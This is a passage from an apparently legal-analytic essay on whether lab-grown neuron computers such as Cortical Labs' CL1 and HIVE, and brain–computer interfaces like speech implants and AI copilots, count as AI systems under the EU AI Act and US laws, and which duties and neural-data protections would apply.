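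The cells come from stem cells that volunteers donated, according to the University of Melbourne's *Brett Kagan features in The Age on the future of human computing*. Technicians turn the stem cells into neurons and grow them on a chip dotted with electrodes, tiny contacts that can deliver electrical pulses and pick up the cells' signals. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), a study by users of the cloud service, reports about 800,000 neurons and 64 electrodes, 60 of them available to the user. The box around the chip works as an incubator and can pump fresh nutrient fluid over the cells.

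### From a smell to a move

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe in detail how such cells can carry out a task. They work for Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe. In their experiment, a simulated figure on a grid of six squares by six has to find food by following its smell. At each step it can go forward, turn left or turn right, and the cells have to choose. A step has four parts:

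1. *Encoding.* Software reduces the smell to a single number, x. This is −1 if the smell is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, and 1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. The software converts x into a pulse rate and sends pulses at that rate through the electrodes in the middle of the chip.
2. *Response.* The pulses make some neurons fire, and these may set off others farther away. The chip records each firing, called a spike, with its time and its electrode.
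3. *Decoding.* Three regions nearer the edge of the chip stand for the three moves. Software counts the spikes in each region and compares them with that region's usual activity. The figure makes the move whose region is the most active by this measure.
4. *Feedback.* If the move earned a reward, the cells receive regular bursts of pulses, which are meant to reinforce the response. Otherwise they receive random pulses, which are meant to unsettle it.

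The conversion in the first step is a straight line between a lowest and a highest pulse rate:

F = F_min + (F_max − F_min) × (x + 1) / 2

If the pulse rate ranges from 4 to 60 a second, a smell from the left produces 4 pulses a second, a smell from ahead 32, and a smell from the right 60. All the input electrodes at the center of the chip deliver the same pulses, so the cells have to respond to different pulse rates with activity at different places along the chip's edge.

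The encoder, decoder and feedback rule are software that stays fixed throughout a trial, so if the figure gets better at finding food, the cells must have changed. In an ordinary AI product, by contrast, the software learns and the hardware stays the same.

### From Pong to the grid

The method goes back to an experiment in which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected human or rodent neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). According to the ethics paper *Playing Brains*, each array held about a million cells, one area received signals about the ball, and activity in another area moved the paddle. The cultures appeared to learn within five minutes of play, while the control conditions showed no learning. Further tests indicated that the cells improved only when the feedback depended on their activity.

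Researchers had mostly chosen the pulses for such experiments by rule of thumb. Zhou and colleagues searched for good ones systematically. They varied six settings: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the strength and width of each pulse, and two settings for the pace of the game. This gave 1,296 combinations, which they tried on 26 cultures over more than 4,000 hours of real-time play. They shortlisted 64, tested each four more times, and found 12 that consistently led to learning.

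For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to a deep Q-network (DQN), a small artificial neural network that learns by trial and error which move scores best. They tried about 9,500 configurations of the DQN and allowed it 150 moves, the same number as the cells. The cells scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN when they played without a break, and 1.25 times as much when they played five rounds of 30 moves with two-minute rests.

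The cells had a real but narrow advantage in learning from little experience. The DQN needed at least four times as many rounds to match them. With up to 200 times as many, it reached about 75% of the maximum score. The task is easy, since a programmer could write a three-line rule that turns the figure toward the smell.

The evidence that the cells did the learning is fairly good. In the best 1% of configurations, the share of moves that matched the smell rose from 39% in the first round to 53% in the fifth, where guessing would give 33%. With nutrient fluid and no cells on the chip, the share stayed near 10%. The improvement also disappeared, on average, when the researchers reassigned the three regions to different moves. The 53% somewhat overstates the cells' typical performance, because the researchers chose those configurations by their results. In the best 10%, the share rose only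 from 35% to 42%. In the worst 1%, it fell from 21% to 16%, so those cells were apparently adapting, but in a way that made them worse at the task.

### Fifteen units, a robot dog and a server rack

In October 2026 Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a system of 15 connected CL1 units, at a conference in Washington. WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026) notes that the results are the company's own preliminary figures. On a grid task, a deep Q-network (DQN) reached about 32% of the maximum score and the best single CL1 reached 40%. Several units that chose moves together reached about 70%, and groups that each specialized in part of the task reached about 80%. In a separate symbol-recognition test, connecting seven units raised accuracy from about 80% to 99%.

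*Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) reports the company's claim that the cells came to divide the work without being taught to. That may be true, but pooling alone can produce large gains. If seven independent units each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. The comparison with the DQN also looks less dramatic beside the navigation study, where software with more practice reached about 75%, roughly HIVE's level.

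A culture that performs well today may do worse tomorrow, and HIVE does address this practical weakness of living computers. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs told WATTBA that useful systems therefore can't depend on one culture working perfectly every time. In HIVE, if one unit stops responding, the others keep working.

The company has also used neurons on a chip to direct a robot dog toward a target on a simple map. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, quotes Kagan calling it "a simple demonstration" and adds that the technology is not yet particularly fast or efficient. The dog is still a useful example for lawyers because its cells influence a physical environment.

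The largest installation outside Australia is in Singapore, where the National University of Singapore's medical school, Cortical Labs and the data-center operator DayOne showed a rack of 20 CL1 units to about 80 guests on 6 August (NUS Medicine, 2026). The partners present it as a way to expand AI capacity with much less electricity. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) reports Cortical Labs' figures of about 25 watts per unit and 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, so the company's figure per unit is believable. But nobody can yet say how much computing the cells do with that power, so the low wattage proves little about efficiency. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as years or decades away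 from challenging mainstream chips.

Hon Weng Chong, the founder of Cortical Labs, says the company is looking for uses in drug discovery, humanoid robots, cybersecurity and fraud detection. The AI Act's research exclusion would not cover commercial products in these areas.

### Flat cultures and organoids

The cultures in the navigation study were flat, although NUS Medicine's announcement refers to "brain-like organoids". Zhou and colleagues grew their neurons on the surface of the chip, in some cases on a layer of supporting cells. An organoid is a three-dimensional piece of tissue whose cells organize themselves to some extent as they would in a developing organ.

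Researchers also compute with organoids. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, reports that several millimeter-wide organoids of human forebrain tissue, used together, recognized Braille characters from touch data with up to 83% accuracy. In Milan, the technology company Reply and the city's university use a CL1 in their work with organoids. Enrico Begey of Reply told van der Ceelen (2026), in *No chips, but living cells*, that an organoid is not a miniature brain because it lacks a brain's complex division into regions.

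Organoids raise harder ethical questions than flat cultures. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* reports that some organoids produce electrical activity similar to that in an EEG, a recording of brain waves taken from the scalp. None of the AI definitions depends on the difference between organoids and flat cultures, so the two would have the same status under the AI Act if they did the same job.

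### The CL1 under the EU definition

A CL1 that steers a figure around a grid easily satisfies most of the definition's seven elements. It operates with some autonomy, because no person chooses the moves. Its outputs are decisions that influence a virtual environment, or a physical one in the case of the dog. Its objective is explicit, because the researchers wrote down the rewards: 2 points for reaching the food, minus 0.2 for hitting a wall, and otherwise an amount that depends on whether the smell gets stronger. The European Commission gives a cumulative reward as an example of an explicit objective. The system would meet the objective element even if the cells had no goals.

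Adaptiveness is optional, but the CL1 has more of it than most AI products. A developer can leave a chatbot's model unchanged for months after release, whereas the neurons in a culture keep changing their connections even when they receive no signals. That leaves two elements open to real dispute.

**Machine-based.** Paragraph 13 of the Commission's guidelines accepts biological systems that provide "computational capacity". This may not settle whether nerve cells on a chip are machine-based, because the paragraph reads like a late addition to a text about ordinary computers. Under paragraph 11, AI systems "are developed with and run on machines", which consist of hardware, such as processors and memory, and software, such as code and operating systems. Paragraph 12 requires an AI system to be "computationally driven and based on machine operations". The concluding remarks refer to deciding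 whether a "software system" is an AI system.

Taken alone, paragraph 13 also covers far too much. A human clerk and a guide dog are both biological systems with computational capacity. The Commission can't have meant to include them, so the clause needs a limit, which paragraphs 11 and 12 can provide. On this reading, living tissue counts when it computes as part of an apparatus that feeds it inputs and reads its outputs. The CL1 qualifies because its cells reach the grid only through electrodes and code, without which the figure would never move.

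A court could reach the same result without paragraph 13, which does not bind it. The Act requires an AI system to be "machine-based", but it does not require every component to be a machine. A device with a chip, a pump and an operating system is based on a machine in the ordinary sense of the words. A maker would reply that the cells do the part that matters and the other components only support them. That argument would be reasonable if the definition depended on where the intelligence is located, but it applies to the system as a whole.

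**Infers.** Recital 12 names machine learning among the techniques that allow a system to infer, but neurons strengthening their connections may not count as *machine* learning. Zhou and colleagues reserve "training" for algorithms that adjust artificial networks and call what the cells do "learning", a distinction a defendant could cite. However, the recital's list is open-ended, and the grid experiment closely fits the Commission's account of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, using feedback from its environment rather than labeled examples.

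Timing causes more difficulty, because a new CL1 has not learned any task. Its cells learn one in the customer's laboratory, from the customer's signals. One paragraph of the guidelines suggests that inference has to take place in the building phase. If so, the CL1 is not yet an AI system when it is sold, and it becomes one when a customer teaches it something.

This would be a sensible outcome, because the customer decides what the pulses mean, what counts as success and what the device is for. A customer who then puts the result into service under its own name fits the Act's description of a provider, while Cortical Labs would be closer to an equipment supplier. That would change if the company sold units already trained to detect fraud.

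### Cells, decoder or whole device

All of this assumes that the "system" is the whole device. A maker who wanted to avoid the Act might argue that the software and the cells should be assessed separately. On this argument, recital 12 excludes the software because it only counts spikes and applies rules that people wrote, and the cells learn but are not a machine. The maker would conclude that the product isn't an AI system because neither part is one.

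The first step is quite strong for the navigation study, where the decoder was a fixed counting rule. It is weaker for the encoder, because Zhou and colleagues used optimization software to find good pulse settings. Choosing among prepared options on the basis of data is level 2 in Poretschkin's scheme, one step above a plain logistic regression. The argument fails for devices with a trained decoder. *3D Bio-Hybrid Device Merges Neurons and Computing*, from Neuroscience News, reports that Princeton University engineers grew neurons around a three-dimensional mesh of electrodes and trained an algorithm to interpret the cells' activity. That algorithm is a pattern recognizer that learns from data, so it would make the device an AI system even if the cells were disregarded.

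The last step is wrong in any case, because the Commission tells readers to look at the architecture and functionality of "a given system", and customers buy and use the combination. If a company could exempt a product by splitting it into parts that each fail the test, it could exempt a conventional AI product the same way, since a file of model weights does nothing by itself and the program that runs it only multiplies and adds as instructed.

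The choice of object matters under American law as well. The table gives the most likely result for each combination.

| Possible "system" | EU AI Act | US defense act for 2019 | US act of 2020 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells alone | Probably out | Arguable, if they are "artificial" | Probably out | Arguable, as "engineered" |
| Software with a fixed decoder | Out | Probably out | Probably out | Out |
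| Software with a trained decoder | In | In | Probably in | In |
| Whole device | Probably in | In | Uncertain | Probably in |

Several branches of the defense definition cover the whole device. One includes artificial systems that can learn from experience, which the cells on the grid did. Another lists "neural networks" as an example. Congress surely meant artificial ones, but it did not write "artificial" there, and a culture of neurons is a neural network in the original sense. A third branch mentions an "embodied robot" that achieves goals by perceiving, learning and acting, which would cover the dog.

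The cells fit the 2020 definition less easily. They meet its requirement of "human-defined objectives" because people set the rewards, but a system must also abstract what it perceives into models and use "model inference" to formulate options. Zhou and colleagues describe the cells as turning raw inputs into meaningful representations, but this is part of their theoretical framework, and they did not measure it. The input in the experiment has only three possible values, so the cells may not have formed anything worth calling a model.

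The word "engineered" in California's definition makes it easier to argue that the cells are included. The cells in the navigation study took months to engineer. Technicians used a sequence of chemical inhibitors to turn stem cells into cortical or hippocampal neurons, froze them, thawed them, placed them on coated chips and let them mature for 60 days. Texas's definition doesn't include the word "engineered". Its phrase "any machine-based system" raises the same questions as the EU text, but a Texas court would have no equivalent of paragraph 13 to help it.

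### Duties written for software

No major AI Act duty applies to a culture that plays Pong. But if a recruitment firm in the EU used cultures to rank job applicants in 2028, that would be a high-risk use, and the Act would require logs, documentation, suitable accuracy and a fresh assessment after major changes. The purpose of each requirement makes sense for living cells, but some requirements take a form that cells can't easily satisfy.

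The *logging* rule requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that someone can later trace what happened. A CL1 can store every pulse and every spike it detects, but it has only 60 electrodes for 800,000 neurons, or about one for every 13,000, so most of the cells' activity goes unrecorded. The recorded activity is also hard to interpret. Linda Ottoboni, who works with the CL1 at the University of Milan, told van der Ceelen that her group collects enormous numbers of spikes and has no reliable method for decoding them. Large artificial networks are hard to interpret too, but an investigator can save a copy of one and run the same input through it repeatedly. A culture may respond differently the second time it receives an input, partly because the first exposure affected it.

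A provider can meet the *accuracy* duty only if it can measure performance, declare it and keep it consistent throughout the system's life. It can't guarantee this with a single culture. Ottoboni can grow 96 organoids under identical conditions, and they will still differ slightly. The recruitment firm could pool many cultures, as HIVE does, or treat them as vaccine makers treat their batches, testing each one before use and again at intervals. The navigation study somewhat supports this approach, because the best settings also worked on cultures that weren't used to select them. In the same study, cultures with poor settings got worse at the task as they played, so the tests would have to continue.

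The Act requires providers of systems that go on learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later behavior. If the firm rewarded its cultures whenever they agreed with a manager, the cultures might learn the manager's prejudices. The firm could switch off learning in software after testing, but its cells would keep changing even if it stopped the feedback.

*Documentation* must describe how the provider designed and tested the system, and the provider must keep it for ten years. A firm could write down the donor's cell line, the growth protocol, the pulse settings and the test results. Zhou and colleagues publish much of this, down to the coating on the chip. But no file can hold the connections among the neurons, which contain what the cells have learned. Van der Ceelen reports that an organoid's training is lost when it dies, and that even the longest-lived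 survive for only several years. A rejected applicant who complained two years later might find that the culture that made the ranking no longer existed and that nobody could rebuild it.

The rules on *change control* fit biocomputers worst. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. A software company can often specify which parameters will change and within what limits, but the maker of a biocomputer can't predict how the cells will change. The most it could specify beforehand is a limit on performance, for example that it will retire any culture whose accuracy drops below 90%. The Act has no provision on whether that would be enough.

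If a replacement culture counts as a new system, the firm would need an assessment every time its cells died, which would make the product unsellable. But if it counts as a spare part, a component that has to learn the whole task afresh would go unreviewed. It is probably more workable to treat the recipe and the acceptance test as the certified design, and the living culture as a consumable that must pass the test. This is easier to defend for HIVE, where each culture is one of fifteen, than for a device that relies on a single culture.

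### Tissue, research and copyright rules

Laws on human tissue also deal with human cells, but they are mainly about consent and safe handling, and they mostly do not cover neurons grown for computing. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act 2004 regulates the storage and use of material from the human body, which excludes material created outside the body. The Act therefore covers a volunteer's skin or blood sample but generally not the neurons that a laboratory later grows from it. The EU's 2024 regulation on substances of human origin applies to cells meant for use in people, such as transplants, and so does not cover neurons used on a chip.

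Research guidelines also cover later work with the cells. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many universities and funders apply, considered brain organoids in its 2021 edition. It found no evidence of consciousness or pain that would justify specialized review, but it asked researchers to watch for ethical problems as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several together. Because that concern is about what might happen to the tissue, an ethics committee applying it would have no particular reason to ask whether a culture ranks women below men. A company that does no academic research may not have an ethics committee at all.

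Copyright determines who can own the results. In 2026, James Griffin, a law professor at the University of Exeter, analyzed how UK law applies to biological computers. According to Scottish Legal News' *Study*, he concludes that neurons are not themselves copyright works, although the code around them could be, and that what neurons produce on their own fits badly with the idea of an author. Copyright in the UK depends on some human contribution, such as skill and judgment, or at least the arrangements a person made for a computer to generate the work.

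Griffin's proposed reform would protect the code that controls the neurons if the living culture is an essential working part of a larger piece of software and a design document shows how the code controls them. That document might also help a safety regulator, because it would record what people decided and what they left to the cells. But the reform would protect only the part that people designed. In the navigation study, that part was a fixed encoder, a spike counter and a feedback rule, none of which learned.

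## Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface (BCI) also connects living nerve cells to software, but the cells are in the user's head. Some interfaces read the brain, some stimulate it, and a few do both. Those that read it range from electrodes surgeons place in the cortex to caps and headbands that record faint voltages at the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). A decoder translates the signals into words, cursor movements or commands to a robot. The user, the decoder and sometimes a second AI program all shape the result, so the boundary between the AI system and the person can be hard to draw.

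### From electrodes to words

One man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, has used a speech interface at home for more than 3,800 hours. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how it works:

1. *Recording.* Surgeons placed four small arrays, with 64 electrodes each, in the part of the cortex that controls the muscles of speech. Wires run through the skin to computers on a cart.
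2. *Measuring.* Every 20 milliseconds, software calculates two numbers for each electrode: how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which roughly counts the firing of nearby neurons, and how strong the signal was. This gives 512 numbers.
3. *Finding sounds.* Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability of each of 39 English speech sounds, or of silence.
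4. *Finding words.* Language models search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sentence that best fits the sounds and is plausible as English.
5. *Output.* The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modeled on the man's own voice before his illness can read them out.

The neural network learned from sentences the man tried to say when the researchers knew the intended words, and from everyday sentences he confirmed the system had decoded correctly. His brain signals drift from day to day, so the network keeps retraining in the background. It trains on about two-thirds of the new sentences and is tested on the rest. A new version replaces the old one only if it does better on the test.

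The man produced almost two million words in this way, at an average of 56 a minute. He had managed six or seven a minute with a head-operated mouse or an expert interpreter. He also used his brain signals to move a cursor, and he kept a full-time job.

The newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right when the researchers gave him sentences to copy. It did less well on his own sentences. He rated 53% as completely correct, fixed another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct. About 8% were wrong. The errors usually look like English, because the decoder uses language models to select plausible sentences. For example, he rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct.

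This is one man's experience, and the interface may work less well for other people. It does not read thoughts in general, since he has to try to speak. Imagined speech is harder to decode. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports word error rates of 14% to 33% when three people silently imagined sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% when two of them used a 125,000-word vocabulary. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't put words in my mouth* that hearing someone else talk can also falsely activate an interface when its user doesn't intend to speak.

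### A copilot for the cursor and the robot arm

EEG needs no surgery, but its signals are much noisier than those from implants. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used a neural network and a statistical filter to turn EEG into movements. To compensate for the noise, they added a second AI program, a "copilot", that estimates what the user is trying to do and helps finish it. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a test with four participants, three without motor impairments and one paralyzed from the waist down.

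In the first task, participants moved a cursor to each of eight targets and held it there for half a second. The engineers had trained the cursor copilot by trial and error over 1.2 million steps. It multiplied the paralyzed participant's rate of hitting targets by 3.9, according to the study's abstract, as reproduced in Special Education Today.

The second task was to pick up a block with a robot arm and put it on a cross. A camera and a vision model located the blocks and crosses. The user steered the arm, but once it came within 2.54 centimeters (one inch) of a suitable block or cross, the arm completed the grasp or release by itself. The supplement to Lee, Kao and colleagues' *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) reports that the paralyzed participant failed all 32 attempts without the copilot and succeeded in 10 of 32 with it. The other three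 participants together improved from 25 successes in 80 attempts to 63 in 80.

With the copilot's help, the paralyzed participant could also move four blocks in a prescribed order in about six and a half minutes. The copilot sometimes hindered him. In one early trial the arm skipped the correct block and picked up another, and twice it failed to release a block over a cross it had reached. The method may suit only some people. The participant steered by attempting to move his legs, and the researchers dropped two other people with paraplegia after a day because the decoder could not reliably recognize their attempts.

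In newer work, the robot does more of the task. Douglas and colleagues, in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, let several users direct several robots, with settings that range from steering each movement to naming a goal. According to the editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, giving the robots more autonomy reduced the users' workload without lowering task accuracy.

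### Three designs under the EU definition

The simplest interface uses an untrained decoder. Suppose a headband clicks a mouse whenever the wearer's alpha waves rise above a level that a technician has set. Alpha waves are a brain rhythm that strengthens when people relax with their eyes closed. The software applies a rule that a person wrote, so recital 12 excludes it. The exclusion probably still applies if the technician studies the wearer's recordings before choosing the level, because a person makes the choice.

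A decoder trained on the user's brain signals is an AI system. The speech decoder learned from labeled examples, like the spam filter in the Commission's example, and it turns new signals into text that nobody programmed. It therefore infers both while its developers build it and while the man uses it. Its output is content, and the emails he writes with it influence a virtual environment. It also keeps learning, so it has the optional element of adaptiveness.

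For the European Commission, a system has enough autonomy if it generates an output that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". The decoder meets this test, although its maker could object that the man decides what to say and the device is only supposed to pass it on. The man intended a particular sentence but could not specify it exactly, and the software introduced the killer whales.

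The Commission's exclusion for mathematical optimization could be awkward to apply to the man's cursor. Card and colleagues first used a linear model, which calculates the cursor's velocity as a weighted sum of brain signals and takes about two minutes to calibrate each day. On day 654 after the operation, they replaced it with a neural network that takes less than one minute. Both models learned from his signals. On the narrower reading of the exclusion, the cursor was an AI system from the start. But if paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes all linear regression, the cursor may have become an AI system only on day 654.

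The cursor with shared control is an even clearer case. Its copilot learned from experience, so the interface would be an AI system even if a technician had set every rule in the EEG decoder. The arm is less clear, because its vision model is trained but its copilot takes over from the user under a fixed rule about distance. If the engineers had typed in the positions of the blocks, that copilot would have contained no AI in the EU sense, yet it would have taken over at the same moment. How much control a user gives up is therefore a poor guide to whether a device is an AI system.

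Robotic legs raise similar questions, though they don't read the brain. Rossi, Gennari and colleagues examined artificial knees and ankles that sense the movement of the user's residual limb in *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?*. The control software has three layers. At the top, a human operator selects an activity, such as climbing stairs, though the engineers hope to automate this. In the middle, a model trained on the movements of healthy people calculates how much torque the joint needs. At the bottom, a standard controller adjusts the motor until the measured torque matches the calculated torque.

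Rossi and colleagues point out that the leg seems dependent to its wearer because it waits for the limb to move, whereas an engineer sees two layers that run without human input. They would exclude a program that detects ground contact using a threshold set by the user. They have not yet decided whether the whole leg is an AI system. I think the middle layer makes it one, because a model derived from data determines how the joint moves, regardless of who selects the activity.

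### Is the user's brain part of the machine?

Paragraph 13 of the Commission's guidelines creates a problem for BCIs because it accepts biological systems with computational capacity as machine-based. Spinhoven (2025), in *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, observes that human brains are largely computers too. If an interface joins a brain to an AI system, it could be hard to say where artificial intelligence ends and human intelligence begins.

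Limiting paragraph 13 to tissue that an apparatus supplies with inputs and reads would not clearly distinguish the cells in the CL1 from the brain of someone using a speech interface. The interface does much the same to its user, since its screen shows words and its electrodes read the cortex. An implant that also stimulates the brain would fit the description even better.

But the rest of the Act treats the person as separate from the system. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" an AI system. Brain signals fit this description well, so the person they come from is outside the system. The autonomy element supports the same conclusion, because nobody could assess a system's independence from human involvement if the human were part of it.

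The Act also covers products that someone designs and a provider puts on the market or into service. If a system proves dangerous, the provider may have to recall it, which means getting it back or disabling it. None of this makes sense for a user's brain. Cortical Labs grows the neurons in a CL1 and sells them with the device, but no provider supplied the neurons of the man with ALS.

The man adapted to the interface, as people adapt to keyboards, and this does not seem to make his brain partly the provider's work. He switched from voicing words to mouthing them silently because it was less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50.

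A harder case would be an implant carrying laboratory-grown neurons meant to connect with the patient's own. Because the company would have supplied those cells, there would be a good argument for counting them as part of the system on the day of the operation. A year later, a surgeon might be unable to separate them from the rest of the brain, and the company could not reasonably recall them.

### Duties for a medical device

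A trained decoder becomes high-risk mainly through medical-device law. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that most AI-enabled medical devices meet both conditions, and a speech implant surely would. Rossi and colleagues think a robotic leg would too, if it is an AI system.

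These duties start in August 2028. Manufacturers wanted to follow medical-device law alone, but legislators kept both sets of rules. By August 2027, the Commission has to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because medical-device law already provides equivalent protection. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform that would make the medical-device rules the main framework.

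A headband that only reads brain waves for games or meditation is not a medical device, so the medical-device route does not make it high-risk. But the Medical Device Regulation does cover equipment that sends current or magnetic fields through the skull to alter brain activity, even when it has no medical purpose.

Most of the high-risk duties suit a speech decoder better than they suit living cultures. For example, a provider must declare how accurate its system is. Card and colleagues' results show why the choice of measure matters. A provider could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy on the copying task, but a buyer would also want to know that the system decoded only about half of the sentences correctly the first time at home.

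The rule on change control fits this decoder quite well, though it fits cultured neurons badly. The provider could document in advance that the decoder will retrain every day and will adopt a new version only if it passes a test. Anyone can check this procedure, even though the new weights are unpredictable.

A log helps investigators find out why a device produced a harmful sentence, but a full log would permanently record everything a person tried to say. The man with ALS could turn on a privacy mode that stopped the recording. A commercial provider could offer similar privacy by logging the decoder's version, confidence scores and any faults, but not the words.

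### Manipulation through a headset

The Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies to every AI system, medical or not. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if that choice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. Recital 29 mentions "machine-brain interfaces" as a possible means of such manipulation.

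The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a game with a headset that secretly trains the player's brain to extract bank details. Nora Santalu of the law firm Bird & Bird, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, doubts that the ban would apply. The research the Commission probably had in mind showed that hackers could learn which brain waves accompany which keystrokes and then guess a password as someone typed it. Santalu compares this to filming someone writing the password down, which is a serious breach of security but doesn't interfere with the victim's choices.

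A copilot is a more realistic danger, because it already changes what the user's signals do. Card and colleagues added a feature that gently pulls the man's gaze pointer toward nearby buttons to make them easier to select. A shopping app could use the same technique to pull a pointer toward "buy". Whether that broke the law would depend mostly on the harm. A few unwanted purchases might not be significant harm, but draining the savings of someone who has no other way to use a computer would be.

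An implant that delivers pulses on a fixed schedule falls outside the definition of an AI system, so Article 5 does not prohibit using it to manipulate the wearer, though medical-device and criminal law may still apply. Vermont's 2025 bill *H.366* defined "consciousness bypass" as the use of neurotechnology to manipulate brain activity with electrical or optical stimuli, a definition that does not depend on whether any software learned from data.

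### Intentions, attention and emotion

Under the AI Act, an emotion recognition system is one meant to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data broadly enough to include brain signals. Taken literally, the definition of emotion recognition covers almost any movement interface, because a decoder infers, for example, that the user intends to move left, and the UCLA copilot infers which target the user wants.

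On this reading, a gaming headset that moved a cursor would become high-risk in December 2027, because emotion recognition is on the high-risk list. That is eight months before the rules for medical implants apply. A court should probably reject this reading. The examples in the Act's recitals are all feelings, such as sadness, embarrassment and amusement. "Intentions" seems to mean states of mind that people reveal without wanting to, whereas someone who moves a cursor wants the computer to know where it should go.

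The Act bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, so it is unlikely to affect a person who types with a BCI at the office. It matters more for employers who monitor their staff. Santalu notes that the Commission counts attention as an emotion or intention but treats fatigue as a physical state, although tired people are also inattentive. A company might therefore describe the same headband as a fatigue monitor or an attention monitor, depending on which rules it preferred.

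The employer could also avoid using AI altogether. Like the headband with the alpha-wave threshold, a program that estimates attention with a fixed formula, such as the ratio between two kinds of brain wave, is not an AI system. The ban would not apply, even though the employee would be under the same surveillance. Data-protection law would still restrict the employer.

### A user with a job

The Act exempts users from a deployer's duties only when they use a system for a "purely personal non-professional activity". The man with ALS used his interface both to talk to his family and to do his job. If he lived in the EU and used a certified version after August 2028, he might count as the deployer of a high-risk AI system when he used it for work. A deployer must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs.

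His employer could be the deployer instead, if he used the interface under the employer's authority. But it would be odd and rather alarming to give a company authority over the device an employee speaks through. It would make more sense to leave these duties with the provider and any clinic that maintains the device. The Act has no special rule for people who depend on an AI system to communicate, and the Commission could usefully address this in guidance. Who is liable for something a person does through a BCI is a separate question.

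### Laws that protect neural data

Several American states instead protect neural data, so it matters much less whether the device contains AI. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* reports five state laws in two years. Colorado's came first, and added neural data to the "sensitive data" in the state's privacy act, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *You Read My Mind*. California followed with no votes against, according to Collins's *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026).

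| Law | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB24-1058 | In force since August 2024 | Signals from the central and peripheral nervous systems, if someone uses them or means to use them for identification |
| California SB 1223 | In force since January 2025 | Signals from both systems, but not inferences from other kinds of data |
| Montana SB 163 | In force since October 2025 | Signals from both systems, but not their downstream physical effects |
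| Connecticut SB 1295 | In force since July 2026 | Signals from the central nervous system only |
| Vermont Act 101 | Governor approved it in May 2026 | Rights to mental privacy, brain-data privacy and freedom of thought |
| US MIND Act | Senate bill, in committee in mid-2026 | Signals from both systems, for a federal study |

The peripheral nervous system is made up of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, so a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm could fall under California's law but not Connecticut's.

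Colorado's condition about identification seriously limits its protection of neural data. A company that sells a speech interface records brain signals to produce words and does not need them to identify the user. Its recordings might therefore get no special protection as neural data, although few kinds of data are more intimate.

The laws of California and Montana are broader, but they cover only part of what a modern interface collects. The man with ALS selected buttons with his eyes, and the UCLA copilot used a camera. Those recordings can reveal what a person wants without measuring a nerve. The robotic legs that Rossi and colleagues studied sense motion, which is a downstream effect of nerve activity, so Montana's law probably does not cover the data they collect. Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* explains that neural data could, in theory, include anything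 that reveals a person's mental activity, so legislators have to set a limit.

States also differ in what they require companies to do with the data. According to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), Montana has the most extensive rules and requires express consent for collection, marketing and research. Connecticut generally allows a company to process neural data only if this is reasonably necessary or the person agrees. Vermont's Act also requires disclosure when AI is used in health and human services, according to ungovr's *Vermont*.

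State laws on brain data would not have stopped the UCLA arm from picking up the wrong block. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such laws, said in Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) that those in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data, not to regulate the algorithm. They cover the headband with a hand-set threshold, which the AI Act does not, but they do not require a decoder to be accurate. They also do little to protect a neuronal culture, because the signals in a dish do not come from an individual's nervous system.

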